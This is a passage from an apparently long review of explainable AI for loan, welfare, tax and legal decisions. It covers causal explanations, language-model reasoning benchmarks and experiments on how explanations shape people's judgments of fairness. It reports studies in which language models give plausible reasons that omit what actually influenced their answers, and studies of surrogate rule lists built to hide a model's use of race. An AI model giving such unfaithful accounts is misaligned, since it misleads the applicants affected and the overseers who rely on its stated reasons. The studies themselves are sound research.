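The first applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow and no guarantor, but the bank has no unsecured exposure. The network gives a risk of 0.66. Without the high expenses the risk would be 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Negative cashflow is also an actual cause, but only under the contingency that the bank's exposure is held fixed. In that case, improving the cashflow would make the risk low. Otherwise, the equations would give the bank unsecured exposure when the cashflow improved, and the risk would stay high.

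Strobel and colleagues argue that these two causes are more informative than the only sufficient reason, which is high expenses together with negative cashflow. But the advantage is smaller than it appears, because a reader who knows that this is the only sufficient reason can already infer, from the duality between the two kinds of explanation, that changing either fact alone, with the others fixed, would reverse the decision.

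The equations matter more for the second applicant, who has high expenses, a guarantor and a non-negative cashflow, but not a high income. This time the bank has unsecured exposure, and the network again predicts high risk.

| Assumption | Actual causes of the high-risk prediction |
|---|---|
| The five facts are independent | income and expenses; income and exposure; expenses and exposure |
| The facts follow the equations | income; expenses and exposure (if cashflow stays the same) |

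Income is a cause by itself under the equations because raising it would also end the high expenses. This odd effect occurs because the applicant is an exception to the first equation, and the background factor reverses that equation whatever the income is.

The modeller could instead have written that expenses are high if income is high *or* some background factor makes them high. The applicant's facts and the network would be the same, but a higher income would leave the expenses high, so income alone would no longer be a cause. The algorithm provably finds every actual cause under a given set of equations, but whether the bank should tell this applicant that income was the cause depends on which equation is true.

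### Food benefits with and without the law's structure

Strobel and colleagues applied the method to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a federal programme called CalFresh in California. Officials reinvestigate a small sample of cases each year to measure how often benefits are wrong. The researchers trained a network on data from these reviews to predict which cases contain an error, so that officials could use the predictions to choose which cases to review.

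Federal regulations define how the network's 20 yes-or-no inputs are related. Ten are basic facts, such as whether the household has an elderly member and whether its assets are at most $2,750. The other ten follow from these, such as whether it has an elderly or disabled member and whether it passes the asset test. The rules can therefore show which combinations of inputs are possible. Unlike the rules in the welfare experiment, they do not determine the correct output, which here is whether a caseworker made a mistake.

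The network flagged households with 11 distinct profiles in the test data. The researchers computed all the actual causes for each profile, then repeated the search as if all 20 inputs were independent.

| | With the rules | Inputs treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of causes per profile | 23 | 50 |
| Range | 18 to 96 | 18 to 475 |

Of the 1,118 causes that the second search found, only 166 exactly matched a cause from the first. Most of the others included more facts than necessary. For example, an explanation might list "elderly member" and "elderly or disabled member" as separate changes when the second follows from the first.

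Another 167, or 14.9%, were spurious, meaning the household would still be flagged once the program had recalculated the facts that depend on the change. For example, an explanation could say that the flag would disappear if the household had no elderly member, while assuming that it still had an "elderly or disabled" member. That is impossible if nobody in the household is disabled.

This test for spurious causes is stricter than the definition of an actual cause, which allows other facts to be held fixed. The first loan applicant's negative cashflow would fail the test, although Strobel and colleagues count it as an actual cause. The 14.9% is therefore best understood as the share of explanations that would not work as advice, because making the change would not remove the flag. That share may be more useful to someone deciding what to do next.

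The figure comes from 11 profiles and a weak network, which classified 62.8% of test households correctly, compared with 60.3% for always predicting the more common outcome. The equations also leave out deductions, state waivers and special kinds of household. Strobel and colleagues warn that a fuller model or a better network could give a different percentage. The causes they list can also include a derived fact such as "eligible", which a caseworker can change only by changing the facts behind it. Even the shorter lists, with a median of 23 causes, are far too long for a letter.

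The method is fast enough for a system of this size, taking a median of 4.6 seconds per profile, compared with 43 seconds for an exhaustive search. It saves time by calculating upper and lower limits on the network's output for many contingencies at once. If the whole range is above the threshold, none of those contingencies can reverse the flag, and the program discards them together.

The number of possibilities still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On artificial problems with a 180-second limit, the method finished every run with up to 28 inputs, two-thirds of the runs with 30 and none with 34. Searching only for causes of up to eight facts allowed it to handle about 38 inputs, with occasional successes at 56, but that restriction would have missed about 40% of the causes on the smaller problems. The size of the network made little difference. All inputs must be yes-or-no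 facts, so a bank would first have to divide incomes into bands.

### Language models that receive the rules

Researchers can also give a language model the rules in its prompt and check its answer against them. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) describes a test that uses chains of witnesses in which each accuses the previous one of lying. The first witness is believable if the chain has an odd number of witnesses. GPT-4o did well on odd chains but poorly on even chains of four or more, because it tended to answer that the first witness was believable. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 chains it was given.

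Newer models can still reach the right decision on flawed grounds. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models rules and facts from areas such as government policy and contracts. In one illustration, a model correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused. The correct ground was that the policy did not cover the claim. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds, ranging from 24.8% to 76.7% across models.

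Under this demanding standard, a model that refuses an application because of one failed condition and skips the rest may count as incomplete even if its argument is valid. The benchmark also does not test whether the stated reasons are faithful.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests whether following a language model's advice after a refusal would have led to approval. It covers 20 models, which explained refusals under seven known sets of rules. More capable models gave valid advice more often, but even the best models' advice got worse as the number of independent reasons for refusal increased.

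Giving valid advice is harder than giving a correct reason. For example, an applicant for the welfare benefit who has £5,000 in capital and is absent from the UK would be refused for either reason alone. "You have too much capital" is a true and sufficient reason, but spending the money would not get her the benefit. Valid advice has to address every sufficient reason at once, and sometimes no such advice exists. In each of the eligibility systems, applicants could have reversed only 7 to 13 of the 30 sampled refusals by changing something they were able to change. The study did not measure whether the models' responses made clear to the other applicants that no change they could make would reverse the refusal.

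## Language models that state moral reasons or translate rules into logic

A bank could give a language model its lending rules and a loan application, and ask for a decision with reasons. One neural network then writes both the decision and the reasons, and nothing forces the reasons to match what produced the decision. Alternatively, the model could translate the rules and the application into a logic program, and a solver could derive the decision from that. The decision is then certain to follow from the program, but the model may have mistranslated the rules or the application.

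### Written reasons and actual choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues tested whether the moral reasons models give fit the choices they make. They gave 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas. In one, the Heinz dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The researchers used three prompts: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher.

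Other language models then sorted more than 600 responses into the six stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg.

| Kind of reasoning | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment and self-interest (stages 1–2) | 1% | about 15% |
| Social expectations and rules (stages 3–4) | 13% | about 65% |
| Abstract principles (stages 5–6) | 86% | about 20% |

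The models wrote in much the same elevated way about every dilemma, and the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference.

For most models, the reasons broadly fitted the choices. The association between the two was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give high-principled reasons for choices that belonged to a lower stage. The gap was smallest for large models trained to reason at length. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and suspect that alignment training, which rewards answers people approve of, teaches models the language of moral principle without tying it to their choices.

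The measure is questionable because Kohlberg's stages describe the reasons for a choice, not the choice itself. One person may refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison and another out of a principle about property. Assigning a stage to the refusal alone requires a further judgment, and the paper's classifications were not checked against human ones.

A model's stated reasons can also fit its choice without having caused it, as when a model refuses a loan because of a foreign surname but cites the applicant's debts. To detect this, an experimenter has to know what influenced the answer, and the easiest way is to introduce that influence deliberately.

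In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, and wrote plausible reasons that left out the pattern. On questions that invited stereotypes, the models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, also often left out what had influenced them. Newer models may disclose more, but a bank would have to test this on the model it uses.

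The bank could change only the surname on an application, as in the tests of credit models, but it would have to run each version several times because a language model's answers vary. If changing the surname makes the refusals disappear, but the written reasons mention only debts, those reasons left out a factor that affected the decision.

### From a tax rule to a program

In the other arrangement, the model writes a program, usually in the logic programming language Prolog. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark of 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, each with a reference program in Prolog.

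In one tax case, Alice has a son, Bob, who has a son of his own, Charlie. Both sons meet the tax code's definition of a qualifying child for 2015. The question is whether Section 152(b)(1) of the code applies to Bob that year. In English, the reference program contains two rules and a fact:

1. A person is a taxpayer's dependent if they are the taxpayer's qualifying child and have not filed a joint tax return with a spouse.
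2. Section 152(b)(1) applies to anyone who is somebody's dependent.
3. Bob is Alice's qualifying child.

Prolog works backwards from the question. To show that the section applies to Bob, it looks for someone who has him as a dependent. The first rule leads it to the fact about Bob and Alice. It then looks for a joint return by Bob, finds none and concludes that he did not file one. It therefore correctly concludes that the section applies.

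This derivation faithfully records the solver's steps, but the program has two faults. The smaller one is a missing definition of joint returns, which would normally make Prolog stop with an error. Dou and colleagues kept only programs that ran cleanly, so the printed version has probably lost a line.

The larger fault is the example's summary of Section 152(b)(1), which is that qualifying children count as dependents. Under the actual provision, a person who is someone's dependent cannot have dependents of their own, which is presumably why Charlie is in the story. The program correctly determines that the section applies to Bob, but it omits the section's effect. If someone added the fact that Charlie is Bob's qualifying child and asked whether Charlie is Bob's dependent, the program would answer yes, which is wrong even though the derivation is valid.

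A reference program for an immigration appeal has a similar flaw. Someone had posted a bond guaranteeing that a foreign national would appear when the authorities asked, and the foreign national did not appear. The person who posted the bond appealed, arguing that the notice to the foreign national was defective because it gave no time or place for the hearing. The program correctly dismisses the appeal. But in the abridged version in the paper, the failure to appear counts as a substantial violation only if the appellant has made this argument. An appellant who offered no defence would therefore not have committed one. Their appeal would still fail on a separate condition, so a check of the final answer would miss the mistake.

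Dou and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model write the reference programs, allowing it two attempts at each. They kept a program if it ran without errors and gave the known answer, and people checked a sample for missing conditions and altered facts. As with the pension model in the previous section, a right answer did not prove that the rule behind it was right.

### Programs compared with direct answers

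Dou and colleagues compared how well models did when they answered directly, wrote a program from scratch, or wrote a program after seeing worked examples. The table gives two models' scores on the benchmark's hardest cases. For tax amounts and baggage fees, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For the other tasks it is macro F1, which weights the two possible answers equally and on which random guessing scores about 50 out of 100.

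| Task | GPT-5.1: direct | GPT-5.1: program | GPT-5.1: program after examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5: direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: program | Claude Sonnet 4.5: program after examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
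| Housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

The better method depends on the task and the model. Programs helped both models with housing law and hurt both on yes-or-no tax questions. On tax amounts, they helped GPT-5.1 and hurt Claude. Each task has only 28 to 80 hard cases, so many of these scores are uncertain by 10 to 20 points in either direction.

The selection of cases also put programs at a disadvantage, because a case became a candidate for the hard set if at least one of six attempts to write a program for it had failed. A program that crashed counted as a wrong answer, although a real agency could pass such a case to a clerk. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often either method would succeed on ordinary cases.

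Dou and colleagues sorted the errors in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In calculating tax amounts, about half came from wrong facts and about a third from the wrong rule. In one tax case, the law treats a widow who keeps up a home for her son as a surviving spouse, with the same tax brackets as a married couple filing jointly. A program that recorded her as single would calculate the wrong tax even if its logic were correct.

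For baggage fees, most errors were in the calculations, such as working out which bags should count as free. Prolog does arithmetic correctly, so the errors were in the formulas the models wrote.

### Agents that search the law

A later approach does without the program. In *DAR* (June 2026), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues gave models the law as a searchable file, along with tools for reading it and running calculations. With the strongest set-up for commercial models, accuracy on the hard tax amounts rose from 30% to 60% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 54% to 69% for GPT-5.1.

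In Dou and colleagues' tests, this approach had mixed effects on open models, although they conclude that it helps the leading commercial models and harms open ones. An open model, Qwen3.5-397B, got the highest score on tax amounts, 77%, up from 53% without the tools. But the same model fell from 19% to zero on baggage fees, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11% on tax amounts. Open models ran out of time in about a quarter of their attempts with this set-up, and each of those counted as a failure, so slowness explains part of the decline.

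GPT-5.1's direct score on the hard tax amounts was 16% in the April paper and 54% in the June paper. The two papers must have run the model differently, so comparing the June paper's agents with the April paper's programs would be a mistake.

An agent leaves a log of the passages it opened and the calculations it ran. A claimant's lawyer could use it to show that the model never opened the relevant section. But unlike a Prolog derivation, the log does not contain the step from reading a section to applying it.

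### When people translate the law first

A model has less to get wrong if people have already translated the law into logic. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, August 2025) measured the difference on 100 invented tax cases. In one version, the model translated both the law and the case. In another, the solver had a hand-written translation of the law, and the model translated only the case, with five similar cases as a guide. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the dollar.

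| Model | Direct answer | Model translates law and case | Model translates case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong | 87 right, 8 wrong |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong | 81 right, 13 wrong |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong | 86 right, 9 wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 right, 26 wrong | 38 right, 10 wrong | 40 right, 16 wrong |

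In the remaining cases the program failed to run properly, and the system gave no answer. Giving no answer is an advantage when errors are expensive. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost of each method from US tax penalties and overpayments, adding $270, the average American's cost of filing, for every unanswered case. GPT-5 would have cost about $16 per case with the hand-translated law and about $299 with direct answers, though the second figure is very uncertain. Neither figure includes the cost of translating the law.

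In *Reasoners or Translators?* (May 2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues tested newer models on the same collection of cases, again with hand-translated law. The solver's advantage on tax amounts had shrunk. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 10% to 82%, but GPT-5.1's only from 82% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 81% to 88%. Direct answers were more accurate on yes-or-no questions, where Gemini 3 Pro got 95% right without the solver and 87% with it.

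Some of the direct answers may have come from memory, because the cases have been public since 2020. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick out the original wording of a case from among close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. The researchers then changed the numbers in both the law and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's direct accuracy fell from 99% to 75% and GPT-5's from 98% to 73%. With the solver, their accuracy stayed at 98% and 95%.

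The comparison favours the solver because it received the altered law already in Prolog, while the models that answered directly had to read and apply the new text. The new questions may also have been harder, because the false ones gave an amount within about 5% of the right one. When models had to calculate the tax themselves, the scores for direct answers fell by less, from 81% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 80% to 74% for GPT-5.

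The solver results also give a rough measure of how often models misrecord the facts. Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that between 10% and 28% of the original tax amounts were wrong, depending on the model, even though the law was correct and Prolog can calculate. Most of those errors must have come from translating the description of a household, which was shorter and tidier than a real file.

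### Obligation, permission and the choice of logic

Tax amounts depend mostly on definitions and sums, but other rules concern what people must or may do, and models make some characteristic mistakes with these. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models of the GPT-4o generation on short inferences. GPT-4o answered about 84% of the simplest ones correctly without examples and 97% with them.

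Surprisingly, most models often rejected the inference from obligation to permission, which says that if you must do something, you may do it. They usually accepted the equivalent inference that if you are not allowed to do something, you have no obligation to do it. For example, given the premise that you must look after your health, GPT-4o refused to infer that you "can choose to" do so. That refusal is defensible because "can choose to" suggests that not doing it is fine too, so part of the error rate may reflect the wording of the test.

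The models also had trouble with negation. If all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, it would be a mistake to conclude that she is exempt, since another rule may require her to submit them. A welfare office that made this kind of mistake would tell a claimant that she qualifies because she passes the capital limit, and overlook the other conditions.

Without examples, GPT-4o also got fewer of the simple inferences right when the statements contradicted common sense (72%) than when they agreed with it (94%). This is worrying for legal work, because statutes often contain rules that people wouldn't guess.

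A solver avoids these mistakes if its logic has the right rules for obligation and permission. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", has no such rules, so someone has to add them. The modal logic KD has operators for both, O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that", and includes the axiom

if O(A), then P(A).

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, January 2026) compared KD with first-order logic and two logics of conditional obligation on 103 short arguments, nearly half of them from bioethics. A language model translated each argument into logic, and the theorem prover Isabelle looked for a proof. If it found none, the model could revise the explanation up to three times. KD did best overall, and with GPT-4o it led to a proof in 78% of cases. First-order logic did best on common-sense arguments, while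 the other logics did better on ethical ones.

In KD, "you must tell the truth" implies "you must tell the truth or lie", an odd result known as Ross's paradox. Ozeki and colleagues count this inference as an error, though the language models they tested tended to accept it.

KD also handles broken obligations badly. Suppose a bank must not leak its customers' data, and must notify them if it does. A simple translation of the second duty is O(if the bank leaks data, it notifies customers). But KD can derive this from the duty not to leak, along with O(if the bank leaks data, it keeps quiet). The two conditional logics can express what a person ought to do after breaking a rule, so they are better suited to laws about remedies and penalties.

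Farjami and colleagues count a success whenever Isabelle can prove the conclusion, whether or not a doctor would accept the premises, so the 78% does not measure accurate translation. In one example, a feverish and confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save their life, and the argument concludes that you ought to give it. When the first proof in KD failed, GPT-4o proposed a new premise: if the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer holds, you ought to treat. This premise makes the proof work by assuming the moral step that the argument was supposed to justify.

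### Checking a translation

Running the program is the easiest check. It catches missing definitions, like the one in Bob's case, but not a misstated law. Farjami and colleagues also use the software to check that the premises don't contradict one another, since a contradiction would let the solver prove anything.

Another check is to accept an answer only if two attempts agree. Jurayj and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and the hand-translated law.

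| Check | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| Two translations agree | 81 | 5 | 14 |
| A translation and a direct answer agree | 47 | 0 | 53 |

Two translations by the same model can contain the same misreading, which is how five wrong amounts passed when translations were compared with each other. A direct answer is more likely to go wrong in a different way, so its agreement with a translation is better evidence. However, this check left more than half of the cases unanswered, and with GPT-5, five wrong amounts still passed it.

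Neither check would necessarily expose a program that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, so someone has to ask it further questions. In the tax case, asking whether Charlie is Bob's dependent would reveal the missing law. In the immigration case, a reviewer could delete the argument about the defective notice and ask whether there was still a substantial violation. Changing the facts also catches a program that merely prints an answer the model had already worked out. The benchmark's instructions for housing cases forbid such programs.

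People still have to compare the program with the law and the claimant's file. In a welfare office, lawyers could review the translated rules once, and again whenever the law changes, because the same rules apply to thousands of claimants. The facts differ in each case, so claimants would have to check their own before the solver runs. A widow would notice, for example, if the model had recorded her as single.

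## How explanations affect people's judgments of fairness

A widow can notice that a refusal letter records her as single, but she can't see inside the system that produced the letter. Participants in experiments on explanations usually can't either, so these experiments can show how an explanation changes what people believe and do, but not whether the explanation is true.

### What a study of people can measure

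Most experiments use one or more of four measures, and an unfaithful explanation can do well on any of them.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | How an unfaithful explanation could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People predict what the model will decide | A surrogate can predict nearly every decision from features the model ignores |
| Detection of unfairness | People say whether the model discriminates | An explanation that always blamed race would expose every racist model, but would also accuse every fair one |
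| Trust | People rate the model or the process | A respectable reason can be reassuring even if it is invented |
| Reliance | People accept or override the model's advice | An invented reason can also be persuasive |

Having people predict a model's decisions from an explanation comes closest to testing whether the explanation is faithful, because a badly wrong explanation usually leads to bad predictions. But people can also predict badly from a perfectly faithful explanation if it is too long or too hard to apply.

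Some experiments don't involve a model. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote explanations for fictional decisions and stated that they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, produced theirs with a random-number generator. Any effect in these two studies therefore can't be due to the explanations describing a model accurately.

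### Rules, weights and examples

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) compared rules with feature weights by asking people to predict a model's decisions with and without the explanation in view. On mushroom data, people who could see the rules were right 79% of the time, compared with 66% for people who could see the weights. When the explanations were hidden, accuracy fell significantly for people who had learned from rules but not for those who had learned from weights. On wine data, people relying on memory made better predictions if they had learned from weights rather than rules.

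Rules therefore seem easier to apply but harder to remember. Forgetting them matters little to an applicant, who can keep the refusal letter, but more to a loan officer, who has to remember how a model behaves.

The length of a rule also matters. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what lay users want from explanations, several participants liked rules because they explain the logic behind a decision, but this advantage shrank quickly as the rules got longer. Short rules could be too general, and one participant complained that a rule for identifying a bird "could apply to so many other birds". *EUCA* suggests showing the full rules and highlighting the clauses that apply to the case.

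In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a decision aid for people with diabetes. The rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither type led to better decisions than no explanation. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

### Four ways to explain an unfavourable decision

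Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation for decisions such as refusing a loan, denying a promotion or charging a driver more for insurance:

- **Input influence** gives a score for each fact.
- **Sensitivity** describes how each fact would have to differ to change the decision.
- **Case-based** explanations describe a similar person from the past. For example, a driver called Sarah learns that Claire, who had a similar record, had an accident the following year.
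- **Demographic** explanations give statistics for people of the same age, sex or income.

In the first online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases. Four groups each saw one style of explanation, and a fifth saw none. The style mostly made no significant difference, except to how fair the process seemed in the loan cases and to how appropriate the factors seemed.

In the second experiment, 65 people saw all four styles for the same applicant, as if four lenders or insurers had each turned the applicant down. This time, style affected how fair the process seemed for both loans (*F*(3, 260) = 7.52) and insurance (*F*(3, 260) = 4.5). These results imply that style accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings for loans and about 5% for insurance. Case-based explanations were rated least fair, most consistently when compared with sensitivity-based explanations.

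A refused applicant usually gets one letter, so the first experiment is the better guide to how applicants would react. A regulator who compares sample letters side by side is more like a participant in the second experiment, and may overestimate how much the style of explanation matters to applicants.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested the same four styles in *Explaining Models*, using explanations of a real model. The model predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data and used race as one of its inputs. Each of 160 crowdworkers saw one style of explanation for six defendants and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. Half of the crowdworkers saw a second model, trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. For two of the six defendants, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction, so those predictions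 were biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense.

People rated the biased decisions as much less fair than the others (*F*(1, 152) = 103.25), and the original model as less fair than the second model. Sensitivity explanations showed the difference between biased and unbiased decisions significantly better than influence scores did (*p* = 0.02). This is expected, since people who saw them were told outright that a defendant of another race would have received the opposite prediction.

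Dodge and colleagues also expected sensitivity explanations to be especially good at exposing bias in the original model, but they found no such effect in their first analysis (*p* = 0.66). The effect became significant (*p* = 0.03) only when they took participants' views on race into account. A third of the participants considered it fair to use race to predict crime, or were neutral about it, and this group did not rate the original model as less fair than the second one. The researchers arrived at this analysis after trying several, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, it is plausible that people think less of a model after learning that race decided a case only if they object to the use of race.

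The biased decisions were also all close calls, with the original model only 52% confident on average. Some people may have objected to the weak evidence rather than to the role of race. One participant who saw a case-based explanation complained that only slightly more than half of the matching defendants had reoffended.

Participants again rated case-based explanations the least fair, although the difference was only marginally significant. These explanations were also a poor guide to the model's predictions, since for 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the past defendants with identical features had the outcome that the model predicted. But participants commented mostly on small samples and how little the explanation told them, so their low ratings don't show that people can detect an unfaithful explanation.

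### Discrimination through a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people notice and correct discrimination. They analysed the responses of 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

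Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanations were influence scores calculated from the model's weights, so they were accurate for the features they showed. The table compares participants who saw explanations with those who saw only the model's predictions.

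| Effect of adding explanations | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (five-point scale) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women accepted | −13 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
| Men accepted | −4 percentage points (not significant) | no change |

The explanations helped people notice direct discrimination but not discrimination through a proxy. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women. Even those who noticed that the model was unfair followed it more closely. Some participants wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", apparently taking the model's negative score as information about the college.

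Explanations also raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. However, the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data more often repaid late, which meant that rejecting more women improved accuracy.

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told people that the model favoured men. They also told some of those who saw applicants' universities which ones were associated with women. Among people with explanations, those given both disclosures then rated the model 0.66 points less fair and accepted 10 percentage points more women. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither explanations nor disclosures. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm the explanations caused.

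A knowledge graph could supply the same missing fact, for example by recording that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. Including this fact in an explanation would probably help people recognise the proxy. Fairer decisions are much less certain, because some participants knew about the bias and still deferred to the model, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

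Goyal and colleagues describe two other studies that also give reasons for caution. Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues found that people considered a model less fair when its explanations highlighted protected features. When people rated the model as less fair, they overrode its advice more often, even where this made the decisions less fair. Xinru Wang and colleagues found that explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions about rental housing, and that people kept doing so after the model and its explanations were gone.

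### A parole experiment with unequal numbers of decisions

In a November 2026 study with more hopeful results, Daish and colleagues asked 48 people to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with recommendations from a simulated AI, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They measured the gap between each person's denial rates for Black and white candidates. The average gap was smallest with the charts, and they conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer.

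However, people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who decided by tossing a fair coin for each of four Black and four white candidates would, on average, get denial rates 27 percentage points apart. The last column of the table gives this average chance gap for each condition.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Observed gap (percentage points) | Average gap from coin tosses |
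|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

The observed gaps are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. Daish and colleagues say they simulated the design beforehand and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions in each condition, but the table suggests that these numbers could account for the whole decline. The study therefore provides little evidence that the charts reduced racial bias. Comparing the same number of decisions from each condition would be a fairer test.

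Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% figure is puzzling. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so someone who is right 60% of the time should normally be right about more than half of their denials. The figure may be low because of how the analysis treated people who denied parole to few candidates or none.

### Readable rules that hide race

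Explanations in the form of rules can also mislead people. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often wanted it to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates, and most often objected to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules classed African-American men who did not pay rent as risky.

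This model was a list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some of the 41 students. The others saw one of three surrogates, which were also lists of rules. Each student saw one list and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9% |
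| Surrogate with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The difference between the first two rows and the last two is much too large to be chance. All four lists had the same format and nearly the same agreement with the model, so this difference apparently came from whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The students' comments support this. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning seems to have had little effect.

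The surrogates could leave out race because other features carried information about it, which also makes fairwashing possible. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading surrogate can agree with the model perfectly. Suppose everyone in one ethnic group rents and everyone in the other owns a home. If a model refuses bail to the first group because of ethnicity, the rule "refuse bail to renters" will match every decision. Measuring agreement separately for each group exposed the fairwashed loan rule, but here it would show 100% for both groups. Changing only the ethnicity in a defendant's record would still reveal that the model uses it.

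Nearly all the students who saw the model's own rules, which were a faithful and readable explanation, rejected the model. The misleading surrogates were just as readable, so a list of rules gives an applicant or a judge useful evidence about a model only if there is independent reason to think the model follows them.

The researchers also let six other students explore several explanations, including ones that showed how the model treated different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can ask their own questions.

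### Trust in a ruling that may be wrong

ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

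On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when its recommendation was explained. Feeling respected by the court accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

The release presents this as good news for courts. It is if the rulings are correct, because people avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal and may accept the result more easily. But people who accept a wrong ruling lose their chance to correct it. Suppose 20 of 100 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and explanations reduce the share of people who appeal from 50% to 40%, whether or not the ruling is right. The court will hear eight fewer appeals against correct rulings, but two more wrong rulings will stand.

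A good explanation should reduce appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. The release describes an experiment that compares explanations with no explanation, but reports no comparison between right and wrong rulings. Feeling respected also doesn't help people tell right rulings from wrong ones. In the Los Angeles food-benefits case, the county's reason was clear and lawful but false, so the woman was right not to trust it. Whether someone in her position also has legal grounds to appeal is a separate question.

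### Untested kinds of explanation

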